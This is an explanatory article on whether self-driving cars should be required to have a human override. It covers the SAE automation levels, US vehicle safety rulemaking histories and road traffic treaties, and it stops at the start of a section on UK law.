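# Mandatory human override of self-driving cars as an international safety rule

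## What does it mean to override a self-driving car?

A mandatory human override rule would require that a person be able to overrule the automated driving system of any self-driving car, whoever makes it and wherever it drives. An override is a human command that takes precedence over what the system is doing. For example, a driver can override ordinary cruise control by touching the brake pedal, which switches it off. An override is harder to define when the system does all of the driving, because the person behind the wheel may be reading a book, everyone aboard may be sitting in the back, or the car may be empty.

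### Who is driving

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels. Its use is voluntary, and it sets no requirements for vehicles. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that carmakers and policymakers nevertheless communicate in its terms and that buyers take the levels into account, but that the scheme is a poor match for what these audiences understand and need. The April 2021 edition is still current, but a revision is pending. ISO's technically equivalent version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is listed as "to be revised".

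J3016 defines the driving task as everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing a destination, route or departure time is not part of it. So a passenger who tells a robotaxi to go to the station instead of the airport has changed the trip without overriding the driving.

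The levels divide this task between person and machine.

| Level | Steering, braking, accelerating | Watching the road and responding | Coping with failures and limits | When a person asks the system to let go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not arise |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Lets go at once |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Lets go at once |
| 3 | System | System | Fallback user | Lets go at once |
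| 4 | System, in set conditions | System | System | May delay |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System | May delay |

The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the technology is driver assistance. The system steers, brakes or accelerates, but the human remains the driver and has to supervise. From Level 3 up, hardware and software that together form an automated driving system (ADS) perform the entire driving task. A Level 3 or 4 ADS works only inside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. Level 3 also requires a fallback user, normally the person in the driver's seat, who is ready to drive when the ADS prompts them. Levels 4 and 5 need no fallback user because the ADS can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable, stopped state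 that reduces the risk of a crash, such as being parked on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro is a current Level 2 system that assists the driver throughout a journey. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that an early access programme would start in selected California cities in December 2026. Reviewers and carmakers often call such systems "Level 2+" or "Level 2++". J3016 rejects these qualified levels because they blur who is supposed to do what. A driver using MB.Drive Assist Pro has the same duties as any other Level 2 driver.

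Level 3 cars, often sold as "eyes-off", are harder to buy than they were in 2025. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, a German driver could watch a film or read in slow traffic, at up to 60 or 95 km/h, in certain BMW and Mercedes models. Mercedes then shelved its Drive Pilot, which left American buyers with no eyes-off car. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* described the withdrawal as temporary. BMW then dropped its Personal Pilot from the 7 Series facelift of April 2026, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Both makers had commercial reasons. S&P Global (2026) put the price at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that worked only in good weather on approved motorways and regularly deactivated. Other makers still plan to sell eyes-off cars. General Motors will start with the 2028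 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026). Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026) reported that Volkswagen has begun tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and plans deliveries for 2027.

Level 4 cars are spreading as taxis. In December 2026 Walford reported that a fully driverless service had just opened on the Las Vegas Strip and that robotaxi fleets were growing on three continents. Everyone aboard these cars is a passenger. A Level 5 car would have to be able to go anywhere a typical driver can, so a taxi that keeps to one city centre does not qualify.

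The automation level depends on which feature is switched on, so a car's level and the occupant's role can both change during a trip. Someone may be the driver on the way to the motorway, a passenger while a Level 4 motorway feature runs, and the driver again at the exit. The feature's design and instructions determine the person's role, regardless of how the person behaves. Under J3016, a fallback user who falls asleep is still the fallback user.

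### Four kinds of override

The mildest override is a brief correction. The driver presses a pedal or turns the wheel a little, the car responds, and the system carries on afterwards. In *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, King (2026) praised the Mercedes system because the driver can nudge the car past tricky spots this way. In an example from J3016, a faulty brake caliper pulls a Level 2 car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. The driver can correct the car's path by steering or switch the feature off.

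Switching off the automated driving system (ADS) leads to a full takeover, in which a person resumes the whole driving task. The ADS may request this with a transition demand (J3016's preferred term is "request to intervene"), and a Level 3 system then keeps driving for at least several seconds. A person may also take over unprompted, and a Level 3 system must then release control immediately. J3016 bases that duty on the role of the fallback user, who needs the controls to respond if something the ADS does not monitor breaks, such as a suspension component.

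This argument doesn't apply at Level 4, where the ADS handles problems itself. Under J3016, the system may therefore delay handing over control. A car in a tight curve may hand over gradually, as the person's steering shows that they are fully engaged in driving again. A car in a fast convoy with very small gaps may leave the convoy first, since a human might not be able to drive safely in it. Designers may also rule out a takeover altogether if they think it would increase the risk of a crash.

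Telling a car to stop requires far less of a person than driving it, because the automated driving system (ADS) works out where and how to stop. J3016 gives the example of a passenger who pulls an emergency stop lever in a vehicle that has no provision for a driver. The ADS then either reaches a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling onto a free shoulder, or stops the vehicle in its path.

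Finally, a person can give an instruction to a car that keeps driving itself. The main form is remote assistance, in which someone outside the vehicle advises or instructs the ADS. In one of J3016's examples, a car has stopped for a large object in its lane, and a remote worker sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, the worker supplies a new path around roadworks. The worker does not steer in either case. Someone who steers or brakes from afar is a remote driver, and if they assume the whole driving task, that is a takeover from a distance. Whether every instruction amounts to an override is debatable. The instruction about the bag does, because the worker's judgement replaces the system's, but advice that the ADS can reject does not.

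Who can give each command depends on where they are and what the manufacturer has built in.

| | Person in the driver's seat | Passenger elsewhere in the car | Remote worker | Police or fire crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brief correction** | Yes, by wheel or pedal, where these work | No | Only if the car allows remote driving | No |
| **Full takeover** | Yes up to Level 3; at Levels 4 and 5 only if the design allows it | Only by moving to a driver's seat with working controls | Only if the car allows remote driving | Only from a driver's seat with working controls |
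| **Command to stop** | Yes, by brake or by request | Yes, if there is a stop lever or button | Yes, if the operator has provided for it | By a signal that the ADS recognises, or through the fleet operator |
| **Instruction** | Yes, for example to start an overtaking manoeuvre | Usually only a new destination, which is trip planning | Yes, by remote assistance | By gesture or loudspeaker if the ADS understands it, or through the fleet operator |

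The last column is the least certain. J3016 mentions a police officer with a loudspeaker who tells traffic to disregard a certain stop sign, and it classes this as a condition that the ADS may sense, like another driver flashing headlamps. The officer can influence the car this way only if the ADS can interpret the announcement. The officer could also contact the company that runs the fleet, since J3016 includes dealing with police and emergency responders among a fleet operator's functions. That takes a phone call or something like it, and the delay could matter at the scene of an emergency.

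### One flooded street

Suppose a car is driving itself through a town after heavy rain, and the next street on its route is under half a metre of water. The automated driving system (ADS) misclassifies the water as wet asphalt and does not slow the car down.

Suppose a self-driving car is heading towards a flooded stretch of road and the driver taps the brake. The car slows, but if the system treats the braking as a correction, it resumes its plan when the driver releases the pedal and continues towards the water. The correction delays the car by only a few seconds. It would be enough if the flood covered only the edge of the lane and the driver could avoid it with a small swerve.

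A full takeover lets the driver brake, back out and pick another street. It solves the problem more completely than any other override, but it also demands the most from the driver. Someone who was watching a film has to look up, understand what is wrong and drive competently before the car reaches the water. A full takeover also doesn't help when nobody is in the driver's seat.

A passenger in the back may see the flood just as early. If she pulls a stop lever in time, the car halts on dry road and she can get out. If she pulls it late, the car may stop in the water. That could still count as a minimal risk condition, because the definition depends on a stable stop and a lower risk of a crash, not on whether the motor floods or the passengers drown.

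A remote worker who can see through the car's cameras could send it down another street, but only if someone notices the problem. Remote assistance, as J3016 defines it, begins when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, and an ADS that mistakes a flood for wet asphalt would not request help. A firefighter at the junction could instead wave the car away, but this works only if the ADS recognises the wave as an order.

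### Why "human override" is too vague for a rule

A rule that every self-driving car must have a human override would have different effects depending on what "override" means. If stopping counts, a robotaxi with a stop lever complies. If a remote worker's instructions count, a robotaxi with no lever complies, though its passengers can't override it themselves. If an override means a full takeover by someone in the car, neither robotaxi complies, and the rule bans every vehicle without usable driving controls. The rule would change little for Level 2 cars, whose systems by definition already release control when the driver asks.

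The one-line rule also does not specify how quickly the system must hand over control. An instant handover could leave someone driving in a fast convoy without the ability to do so, but a system that can set its own delay is hardly subject to an override at all. The rule also does not settle whose command prevails when a passenger pulls the stop lever on a level crossing and a remote worker tells the car to keep going.

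It is also unclear which systems the rule would cover. J3016 does not class automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car as driving automation, because it intervenes only for a moment. In a car with an automated driving system (ADS), the same kind of braking is part of the ADS. A duty to let people override the ADS would therefore cover emergency braking in a robotaxi but not in a family car with cruise control. That may be the right result, but legislators should choose it deliberately. Everyday terms are little help in drafting the rule, because J3016 deprecates both "self-driving" and "control".

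An override rule would also have to be enforced on vehicle designs, and countries regulate these differently. Under type approval, an authority certifies a design before the manufacturer may sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the standards and the authority enforces them afterwards. Type approval allows countries to recognise one another's approvals. The EU, Japan, South Korea and others apply UN Regulations and do this under a 1958 treaty, so a manufacturer need not seek a fresh approval under the same regulation in each market (Inside Global Tech, 2026). A 1998 treaty, which includes the United States, China and Canada, produces global technical regulations. These take effect in a country only when that country writes them into its own law.

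Rules for cars with a driver require an override, while newer rules for driverless vehicles restrict it or do without manual controls. Inside Global Tech reports that the UN's draft rules for automated driving systems (ADS) treated disabling the manual controls while the ADS is active as a safeguard against misuse. When the UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026, it also amended about 90 older regulations to extend them to vehicles without traditional driver controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

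## Why would one override rule apply to every manufacturer?

If the rule only required an override, each manufacturer could still choose its own button, delay and warning light. The main reason to prescribe a common design is that people often drive unfamiliar cars, such as rented, borrowed or office cars, and may learn how the override works only when they need it.

### The same action in every car

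On 28 August 2009, a California Highway Patrol officer was driving a loaned Lexus ES 350 near San Diego when a floor mat apparently trapped the accelerator. The car crashed at very high speed, killing all four people in it. In an older car, turning the key would have cut the engine. The Lexus had a push button that stopped the engine at once when the car was stationary, but had to be held for up to three seconds when it was moving. There was no instruction about this on the dashboard. The crash is central to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), a proposal from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

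Nobody knows whether the officer tried the button. In another California crash, in 2007, the driver of a Toyota Camry pressed his several times, unaware that he had to hold it down. His car hit another car and killed its driver.

Toyota's button had to be pressed for three seconds, but designs varied among manufacturers. Some buttons responded to a tap and others to a longer press. Some cars shifted into neutral and left the engine running, and some would not shut down at all while moving. Manufacturers treated a moving car differently because an arm or a bracelet could knock the button and shut off the engine in traffic.

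NHTSA proposed that the button for shutting off the engine or motor work the same way in every car that has one. The driver would hold it for half a second, whether the car was moving or not, and the engine or motor would have to shut off within one second of the first push. SAE's recommended practice allowed a hold of anywhere from half a second to two seconds in a moving car. NHTSA rejected that range because the button would still have worked differently from car to car.

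Keeping the override action the same in an emergency as in a car park matters as much as keeping it the same across manufacturers. NASA engineers who examined Toyota's cars for NHTSA observed that people in an emergency fall back on the procedure they have practised. If that is right, a special emergency gesture would work badly even if every car had the same one, because most drivers would never have used it. A common override should be something people already do on ordinary trips, such as pressing the brake.

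The evidence behind the proposal was thin. Much of it came from owners' complaints, most of which NHTSA had not followed up. The agency could not estimate the national benefit, but it argued that the change would cost so little that preventing one serious injury in three years would justify it.

Driving automation creates the same problem. Someone used to a Mercedes with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which keeps steering after the driver nudges the wheel, might make a small correction in another car, let go, and find that the system has stopped steering. The case for a common procedure is even stronger for fire crews, who have to deal with every brand.

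However, people may adapt to a new control faster than this argument assumes. US rules once required nearly all motorcycles to have the rear brake under the rider's right foot, while scooters in Europe and Asia commonly had it on the left handlebar. When the Italian maker Aprilia asked for an exemption, NHTSA worried that riders would brake more slowly with an unfamiliar layout. Aprilia hired an engineering firm to compare reaction times on scooters with and without a foot brake. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Motorcycle Controls and Displays* (2005), American riders did not seem to hesitate with the hand lever and may even have braked sooner. The crash studies NHTSA reviewed showed no connection between brake position and crashes.

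That was one small test, paid for by a company that wanted the exemption. It also involved a brake, which riders learn quickly because they use it constantly. A driver might go months without overriding an automated driving system (ADS), so the scooter result is weak evidence of how someone unfamiliar with the car would cope.

NHTSA still refused to let the makers choose. From 2006 it required the left-hand lever on all scooters without a clutch, and it told the makers that a lack of research did not show that mixed layouts were safe. A regulator that took the same view of overrides would standardise them without waiting for data on crashes caused by confusion.

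### The fixed order of gears

Drivers of automatic cars already benefit from a common rule on gear order. In the 1950s and early 1960s, many American cars ordered their gears park, neutral, drive, low, reverse. Because low was next to reverse, a driver who meant to reverse but didn't lift the lever far enough could shoot forwards while looking backwards. Gear Patrol's *Ever Wonder Why Your Car's Shifter Goes P-R-N-D?* recounts how the safety campaigner Ralph Nader attacked this arrangement in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, using five accidents as examples. *Report from the Editor*, an editorial in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, called the lack of uniformity a hazard, especially for fleet drivers who use more than one make.

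The federal government first set a gear order for the cars it bought, in a January 1965 standard that specified park, reverse, neutral, drive, low. Curbside Classic's *The Mysterious Disappearance of the Chrysler Pushbutton Automatic* (2017) notes that General Motors had dropped its last cars with the old order after the 1964 model year, perhaps because it expected the rule.

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 102 then extended the main idea to cars on general sale. *Standard No. 102* (2011), as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires neutral to lie between forward and reverse. On a steering-column lever, any park position must be at the end, next to reverse. The driver must also be able to see which position is selected. The standard does not require a lever. Curbside Classic concludes that Chrysler dropped its push-button gearbox for business reasons, although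 a popular story blames the government. Designers have continued to use the freedom the standard leaves them. One correspondent sent NHTSA diagrams of nine electronic shift patterns, none of which included a park position.

The fixed order has not made every gear selector easy to use. Willems (2017) reported in *Government Gearshifts?* that Fiat Chrysler had recalled more than one million vehicles with a confusing gearshift, after cars rolled away and caused several injuries and a death. Fiat Chrysler added software that puts the car in park automatically, and Ford added a similar feature to its Fusion, which has a rotary dial. Both companies changed what the car does after a mistake but kept the order of the gears.

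Technology has also made some of the wording outdated. FMVSS No. 102 used to require that the engine starter be inoperative whenever the lever was in a forward or reverse position. NHTSA revised this in 2005, and the standard now allows an engine to stop and restart by itself in a forward gear. Similarly, when SAE International republished its recommended gear sequence in 2017, it warned that the sequence was not fully in line with current industry developments.

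Driverless cars are the latest vehicles that don't fit an existing rule. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would drop the gear display requirement for vehicles that have an automated driving system (ADS) and no manually operated driving controls. The display is meant to stop a person from selecting the wrong gear, but in these vehicles the ADS selects the gear. NHTSA expects that manufacturers would otherwise request exemptions rather than install a useless display.

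The proposal is narrow because any vehicle with manual controls would still have to meet every existing requirement, whether or not it has an ADS. NHTSA had received 11 comments when the comment period closed in April 2026. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, still describes the change as a proposal and lists similar exceptions for windscreen wiping, defrosting and tyre placards. NHTSA would therefore keep the common rules for cars that a person can drive and remove them, one at a time, for cars that nobody aboard can drive. A universal override rule that required a full takeover would reverse this approach.

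### Brakes that override the accelerator

The Lexus crash also helped prompt a proposal for a compulsory override, though of a stuck accelerator pedal rather than an ADS. Braking while the accelerator is trapped sets off what NHTSA called a "tug-of-war" between the engine and the brakes. The open throttle also weakens the vacuum that helps the driver push the brake pedal, and pumping the pedal can use up what is left. With a brake-throttle override, the car's software cuts the engine's power when both pedals are down.

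NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems*, published in April 2012, would have required the feature in light vehicles with electronic throttles. It would also have required each vehicle to stop within a set distance with the accelerator still pressed. NHTSA had no statistical estimate of the deaths or injuries this would prevent, but believed the feature would prevent most crashes caused by a stuck pedal.

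Another argument for binding every manufacturer is that a company should not be able to undercut its rivals by leaving out a safeguard. The history of brake-throttle override is a good test of this argument, and no company left the feature out for long. Almost all light vehicles of the 2012 model year were set to have it before NHTSA required it, and by model year 2018 all of them did. The feature was cheap in cars with electronic throttles, and makers were under unusually strong pressure to add it. Toyota recalled over 10 million vehicles and paid a $1.2 billion fine over unintended acceleration, according to The Truth About Cars' *Feds Pull a U-turn on Mandatory Brake-Throttle Override* (2019).

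The undercutting argument is stronger for expensive equipment. A robotaxi company that leaves out the steering wheel and pedals saves money on every vehicle, while a rival that keeps them for safety bears the cost, so voluntary adoption seems much less likely. But the argument works only if the controls make the car safer. Otherwise, the rule would make every manufacturer pay for a useless safeguard.

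NHTSA withdrew the proposal in May 2019. It reasoned in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019) that there was no safety need for the rule because every new light vehicle already had the feature and the agency did not expect any maker to remove it. It also cited substantial difficulties in writing objective tests. Carmakers had asked what speed, gear and pedal positions a test would use. Some drivers had objected that the override would interfere when they pressed both pedals on purpose, for instance when changing gear in a manual car.

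The politics had changed too. The Los Angeles Times' *Auto safety regulator scraps its proposal to prevent unintended acceleration* (2019) reported that President Trump considered such regulations an unnecessary burden on industry. The carmakers' trade group welcomed the proposal's withdrawal, while Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety argued that a rule was still needed.

Levine had a point, because every car can have a feature without it working equally well in all of them. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that dropping the rule meant NHTSA would set no braking distance or other performance requirement for these systems. Two cars may both have the feature and still take different distances to stop. ADS overrides could vary in the same way if regulators relied on manufacturers to fit them voluntarily.

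### Comparable crash data

To compare the safety of two companies' systems, a regulator needs both companies to count the same events. If one records every touch of the wheel as an override and the other records only full takeovers, the first company's system will appear to need human intervention more often, even if the two cars drive equally well.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, asked NHTSA for reports that would make comparison easier. It wanted crash reports to include whether the ADS was outside its operational design domain, whether it had asked a person to intervene, whether it had begun to move to a minimal risk condition and whether anyone had used remote assistance. It also wanted companies to report the miles driven with the ADS on, since a count of crashes means little without them. The list leaves out takeovers that a person starts unprompted, which is an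 important gap because they may show where the system failed to notice a danger.

This is a good argument for a common definition of an override, but a weak one for requiring the same control in every car. Regulators could require every company to report each kind of human command in the same way, even if their cars worked differently. They could do this before there is agreement on whether every car must have an override.

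### Fixing the result and leaving the means open

Manufacturers mainly object that a prescribed control freezes whatever design was common when officials wrote the rule. For example, NHTSA adopted the motorcycle standard in the early 1970s, when the overwhelming majority of motorcycles sold in the US had a foot-operated rear brake. Decades later, makers of ordinary European and Asian scooters needed temporary exemptions from it to sell them in the US.

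To write an exception, NHTSA had to define a scooter, which no US law or industry standard did. Suzuki warned that a definition could quickly become outdated. NHTSA then defined a scooter as having a platform or built-in rests for the rider's feet and a low section in front of the seat.

An override rule would need a similar boundary between cars that someone aboard can drive and cars that no one aboard can. Since 2022, US regulations have defined "manually operated driving controls" as controls that an occupant uses for sustained steering or speed control and that are positioned so that an occupant can use them. A steering wheel that folds away while the automated driving system drives would be hard to classify under that definition, since an occupant could use it for only part of the trip.

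The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, wants rules to set safety objectives and let manufacturers decide how to meet them. It was commenting on the UN's draft global technical regulation for automated driving systems, but the same approach could apply to an override. US rules and proposals have differed in how much freedom they give manufacturers.

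| US rule or proposal | What it fixes | What the maker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gear selector (FMVSS No. 102) | Neutral between forward and reverse, and a visible display | Lever, dial or buttons |
| Motorcycle engine stop switch (FMVSS No. 123) | A switch on the right handlebar | How the switch operates |
| Stop button in keyless cars (2011 proposal) | A half-second press, with power off within one second of the first push | Where the button goes |
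| Brake-throttle override (2012 proposal) | A stop within a set distance with the accelerator pressed | How the car cuts the power |

The engine stop switch on motorcycles is a useful comparison because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 123; Motorcycle controls and displays* (2011) requires one on every motorcycle it covers, whoever makes it. When a moped company asked in 1980 whether it could use a push-in switch, NHTSA's chief counsel, Frank Berndt, replied that it could, provided the switch was on the right handlebar. In another letter, NHTSA accepted that brakes which cut a stuck throttle on an electric motorcycle were an engine stop control in the general sense. A compulsory override has therefore coexisted with new technology for decades, partly because officials have interpreted the requirement broadly.

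Even a rule that leaves the means open would need a measurable result, because US law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms. The Alliance itself complained that the UN draft's benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver" had no objective measure. A rule that an override must be "effective" or "timely" would invite the same complaint. Regulators would have to specify a time, a distance or a pedal force, and each number would restrict designers a little.

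A rule that specified only the result would also conflict with the argument about unfamiliar cars. One maker could use a button, another a lever and a third a spoken command, and all three could pass the test, so someone in a rental car would be no better off. To help that person, the rule would have to specify the action as well.

For cars with pedals and a steering wheel, the best compromise is probably to specify an action that drivers already know, such as pressing the brake, and what the car must do in response and how soon. Manufacturers could then choose the sensors and software and add other ways to override the ADS. For cars without pedals, regulators would have to specify a result instead, such as the car stopping safely after a passenger's command. One rule could contain both requirements, but the override would not be the same in every car.

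Manufacturers would rather design one override than a different one for each market. The Alliance argued that differences between US states or between countries raise costs and delay new vehicles, and it supported adoption of the UN regulation despite its objections to the draft. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much the common rule should prescribe.

### Who wants a compulsory override

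The most direct demands have been for a person on board. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, supported both bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. Unlike a universal override rule, the bills covered only staffing in one class of vehicle in one state, and requiring an operator does not determine how quickly the truck must respond to that operator's commands.

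Road-safety and motoring groups have asked for other things. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, responded to the UN's June 2026 adoption of ADS rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). It wants the roles of driver and fallback user to be clear and consistent across sets of rules, and no transfer of responsibility to the user while the system is driving. It does not ask for a compulsory override, which could make the second aim harder to achieve because someone who could have intervened is easier to blame for not doing so.

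The public favours strict regulation of autonomous vehicles, but that doesn't mean people want a human override. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted looser ones. In a January 2026 survey, 89% said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. Someone who wants the strictest possible standards might support manual controls, or might want them removed if they turned out to cause crashes.

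Respondents to the 2024 survey also thought, by 52% to 21%, that their local government should keep the power to decide whether and how autonomous vehicles may use local roads. This suggests that a single worldwide rule could meet public opposition. No government, union or safety group appears to have proposed one override rule for every self-driving car in every country.

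## Do road traffic treaties and national traffic laws require an override?

No road traffic treaty requires every self-driving car to have an override. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention, a driver override is one of two ways to make an automated system acceptable. Since 2022, the convention has also let countries allow cars with no driver on their own roads. National laws vary. Germany requires an override in any automated car that has a driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution, but it does not specify how the car must respond when that person takes control.

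### Which countries the treaties bind

Two treaties set common traffic rules so that people can drive abroad. They bind governments, not carmakers, so a treaty duty on drivers takes effect through each country's own traffic law.

Article 8 of the older treaty, the 1949 Geneva Convention, requires every vehicle to have a driver and drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Its parties include the United States, Japan, South Korea and Spain. The Vienna Convention contains the same two duties and replaces the Geneva text between countries that have joined both.

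The United Nations' status record for the 1968 *Convention on Road Traffic* (the Vienna Convention) lists 91 parties, including Germany and, since 2018, the UK. South Korea and Spain signed it but never ratified it. The United States, Japan and China are not parties, and mainland China has not joined the Geneva Convention either. An override duty in the Vienna Convention would therefore not bind three of the world's largest car markets. Parties can also opt out of particular provisions. Norway has a reservation to Article 8(5), which requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles.

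The Geneva Convention does not define control. Automated driving breaches the treaty if control means steering all the time, but if it means being able to step in, the treaty comes close to requiring an override. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation documents, lists a December 2014 proposal to amend its Article 8, but the treaty never gained clauses like those later added to the Vienna Convention. American authorities evidently do not read Article 8 as a ban on driverless cars, since robotaxis carry passengers in the United States with nobody in the driver's seat.

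### From a driver in control to no driver

Under Article 8(1) of the *Convention on Road Traffic*, "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver." Article 8(5) requires that driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times, and applies equally to people guiding animals. Article 13(1) requires drivers to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and carry out any required manoeuvre.

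Modern driver assistance systems were the first to raise doubts about compliance with Article 8(5). In 2013 OICA, the international association of carmakers, proposed new treaty language in response, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013). Level 3 cars were harder to reconcile with the treaty because their drivers may look away from the road. The Bundestag's research service wrote in 2018 that automated driving from Level 3 up had until recently been impermissible, or at least problematic.

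Governments responded with Article 8(5bis), which took effect in March 2016. It covers all vehicle systems that influence how a vehicle is driven, including driver assistance and automated driving systems (ADS). A system counts as compatible with Articles 8(5) and 13(1) if it meets the conditions for construction, fitting and use in international vehicle rules, such as UN Regulations, or, failing that, if it "can be overridden or switched off by the driver".

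| Does the system meet the international vehicle rules? | Can the driver override it or switch it off? | Is it compatible with Articles 8(5) and 13(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Not automatically |

Article 8(5bis) therefore does not require every system to have an override, because a system that meets the international rules needs none under the treaty. Those rules may require one, but the duty then comes from a vehicle regulation, which regulators can change without amending the treaty.

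Article 8(5bis) lists circumstances in which countries must treat a system as compatible, but it does not expressly ban a system that fails both tests. A government could still argue that the driver of some other system is "able to control" the car in the ordinary sense, though this would be difficult if the driver could neither override the system nor switch it off.

The wording doesn't specify the kind of override either. An off switch is enough, even if the driver can't make a brief correction. It also sets no time limit, so a system that took ten seconds to release control might qualify. But the driver must be able to use the override, so a stop lever for passengers in the back would not count.

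Article 8(5bis) did nothing about the requirement in Article 8(1) that a vehicle have a driver. Article 34bis dealt with that. It has been in force since 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021), the Dutch government's treaty record. The text appears in UNECE's *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2020). UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the negotiations on both road traffic rules and vehicle rules. A vehicle satisfies the driver requirement while it is using an ADS that complies with

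- the country's technical regulations and any applicable international legal instrument on vehicles, and
- the country's legislation on how such vehicles operate.

The UK government (2021) described this as "deeming" the driver requirement to be satisfied.

Article 34bis does not mention an override. The duties in Articles 8(5) and 13(1) are better read as duties of drivers, and an empty car has nobody aboard to owe them. A cautious lawyer might still argue that someone must be able to control the vehicle, because Article 34bis does not expressly set those duties aside. A country can make an override one of its own conditions for driverless cars, but the treaty does not oblige it to.

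### Cars that cross a border

Under Article 34bis, a country's approval of automated driving applies only within its own territory. Suppose a driverless taxi that complies with German law takes a passenger from Kehl across the Rhine to Strasbourg. Germany's approval would not satisfy the driver requirement in France, so the taxi would also have to comply with French technical regulations and legislation on automated driving. If France required a passenger override and Germany did not, a taxi without one could be legal in Kehl but not in Strasbourg.

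A new treaty could close this gap. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1), the UN body responsible for the Geneva and Vienna Conventions, set up an expert group to draft a legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic. UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022) built on a paper by experts from France, Germany and Sweden and set milestones for the drafting.

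In February 2023, WP.1's parent body, the Inland Transport Committee, made a decision that led the group of experts to revise its terms of reference. The group was still discussing the revision that November, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *UNECE 7th session of the Group of Experts* (2023). A timetable for the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) shows an afternoon session planned for 9 December 2025.

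Attention has since moved partly to an informal working group on the safe use of automated driving systems in traffic. UNECE's *Annotated Provisional Agenda for the eighty-eighth session* (2026), prepared for the Inland Transport Committee's February meeting, reported that WP.1 had approved the group's terms of reference. The co-chairs come from Japan, Switzerland and the United States. Two of those countries are outside the Vienna Convention, so the group may be better placed to find common ground between the two treaties. The agenda's item on road traffic safety did not mention the draft legal instrument.

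As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that governments have adopted the instrument. Its omission from one agenda does not prove that they have abandoned it, but no treaty on automated vehicles in international traffic is ready for countries to join. WP.1 adopted a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles in 2018, but it is only a recommendation and could not impose an override duty.

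### Germany requires an override at any time

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in June 2017, a year after Article 8(5bis) took effect. Section 1a of the Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 1909) permits "highly or fully automated" driving functions only if the driver can manually override or deactivate them at any time. The function must also recognise when the driver needs to take over and warn the driver early enough to do so. The manufacturer must declare in the system description that the vehicle meets these conditions.

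German law is stricter than the Vienna Convention because it makes the override compulsory. The automated driving function must also meet the international rules or hold a special EU approval for new technology, and meeting one requirement doesn't exempt a carmaker from the other.

The law firm Gleiss Lutz equates "highly automated" with Level 3 and "fully automated" with Level 4, while another firm, Ashurst, describes the cars covered by the 2017 law as Level 3. The difference matters because J3016 allows a Level 4 system to delay a handover. Gleiss Lutz's reading fits the statute better, since the statute names fully automated functions separately. If that reading is right, a Level 4 car in Germany could not delay a handover to its driver, unless a court accepted a short delay as compatible with "at any time", which the statute does not define in seconds.

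Under German law, the person who activates the function remains the driver, even while the system steers. Section 1b allows the driver to turn away from the traffic but requires them to stay alert enough to resume driving. They must do so without delay when the system prompts them to, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer exist. The driver therefore has a right to override the system and sometimes a duty to do so.

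Germany has limited experience with the law. When the government evaluated it in a report published by the Bundestag, Germany had not yet registered any cars with such a function. BMW and Mercedes later sold Level 3 systems there and then withdrew them. In 2021, Germany passed separate rules for cars that need no driver. These rules require that a remote supervisor or the passengers be able to deactivate the system.

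### The UK protects the person who could take control

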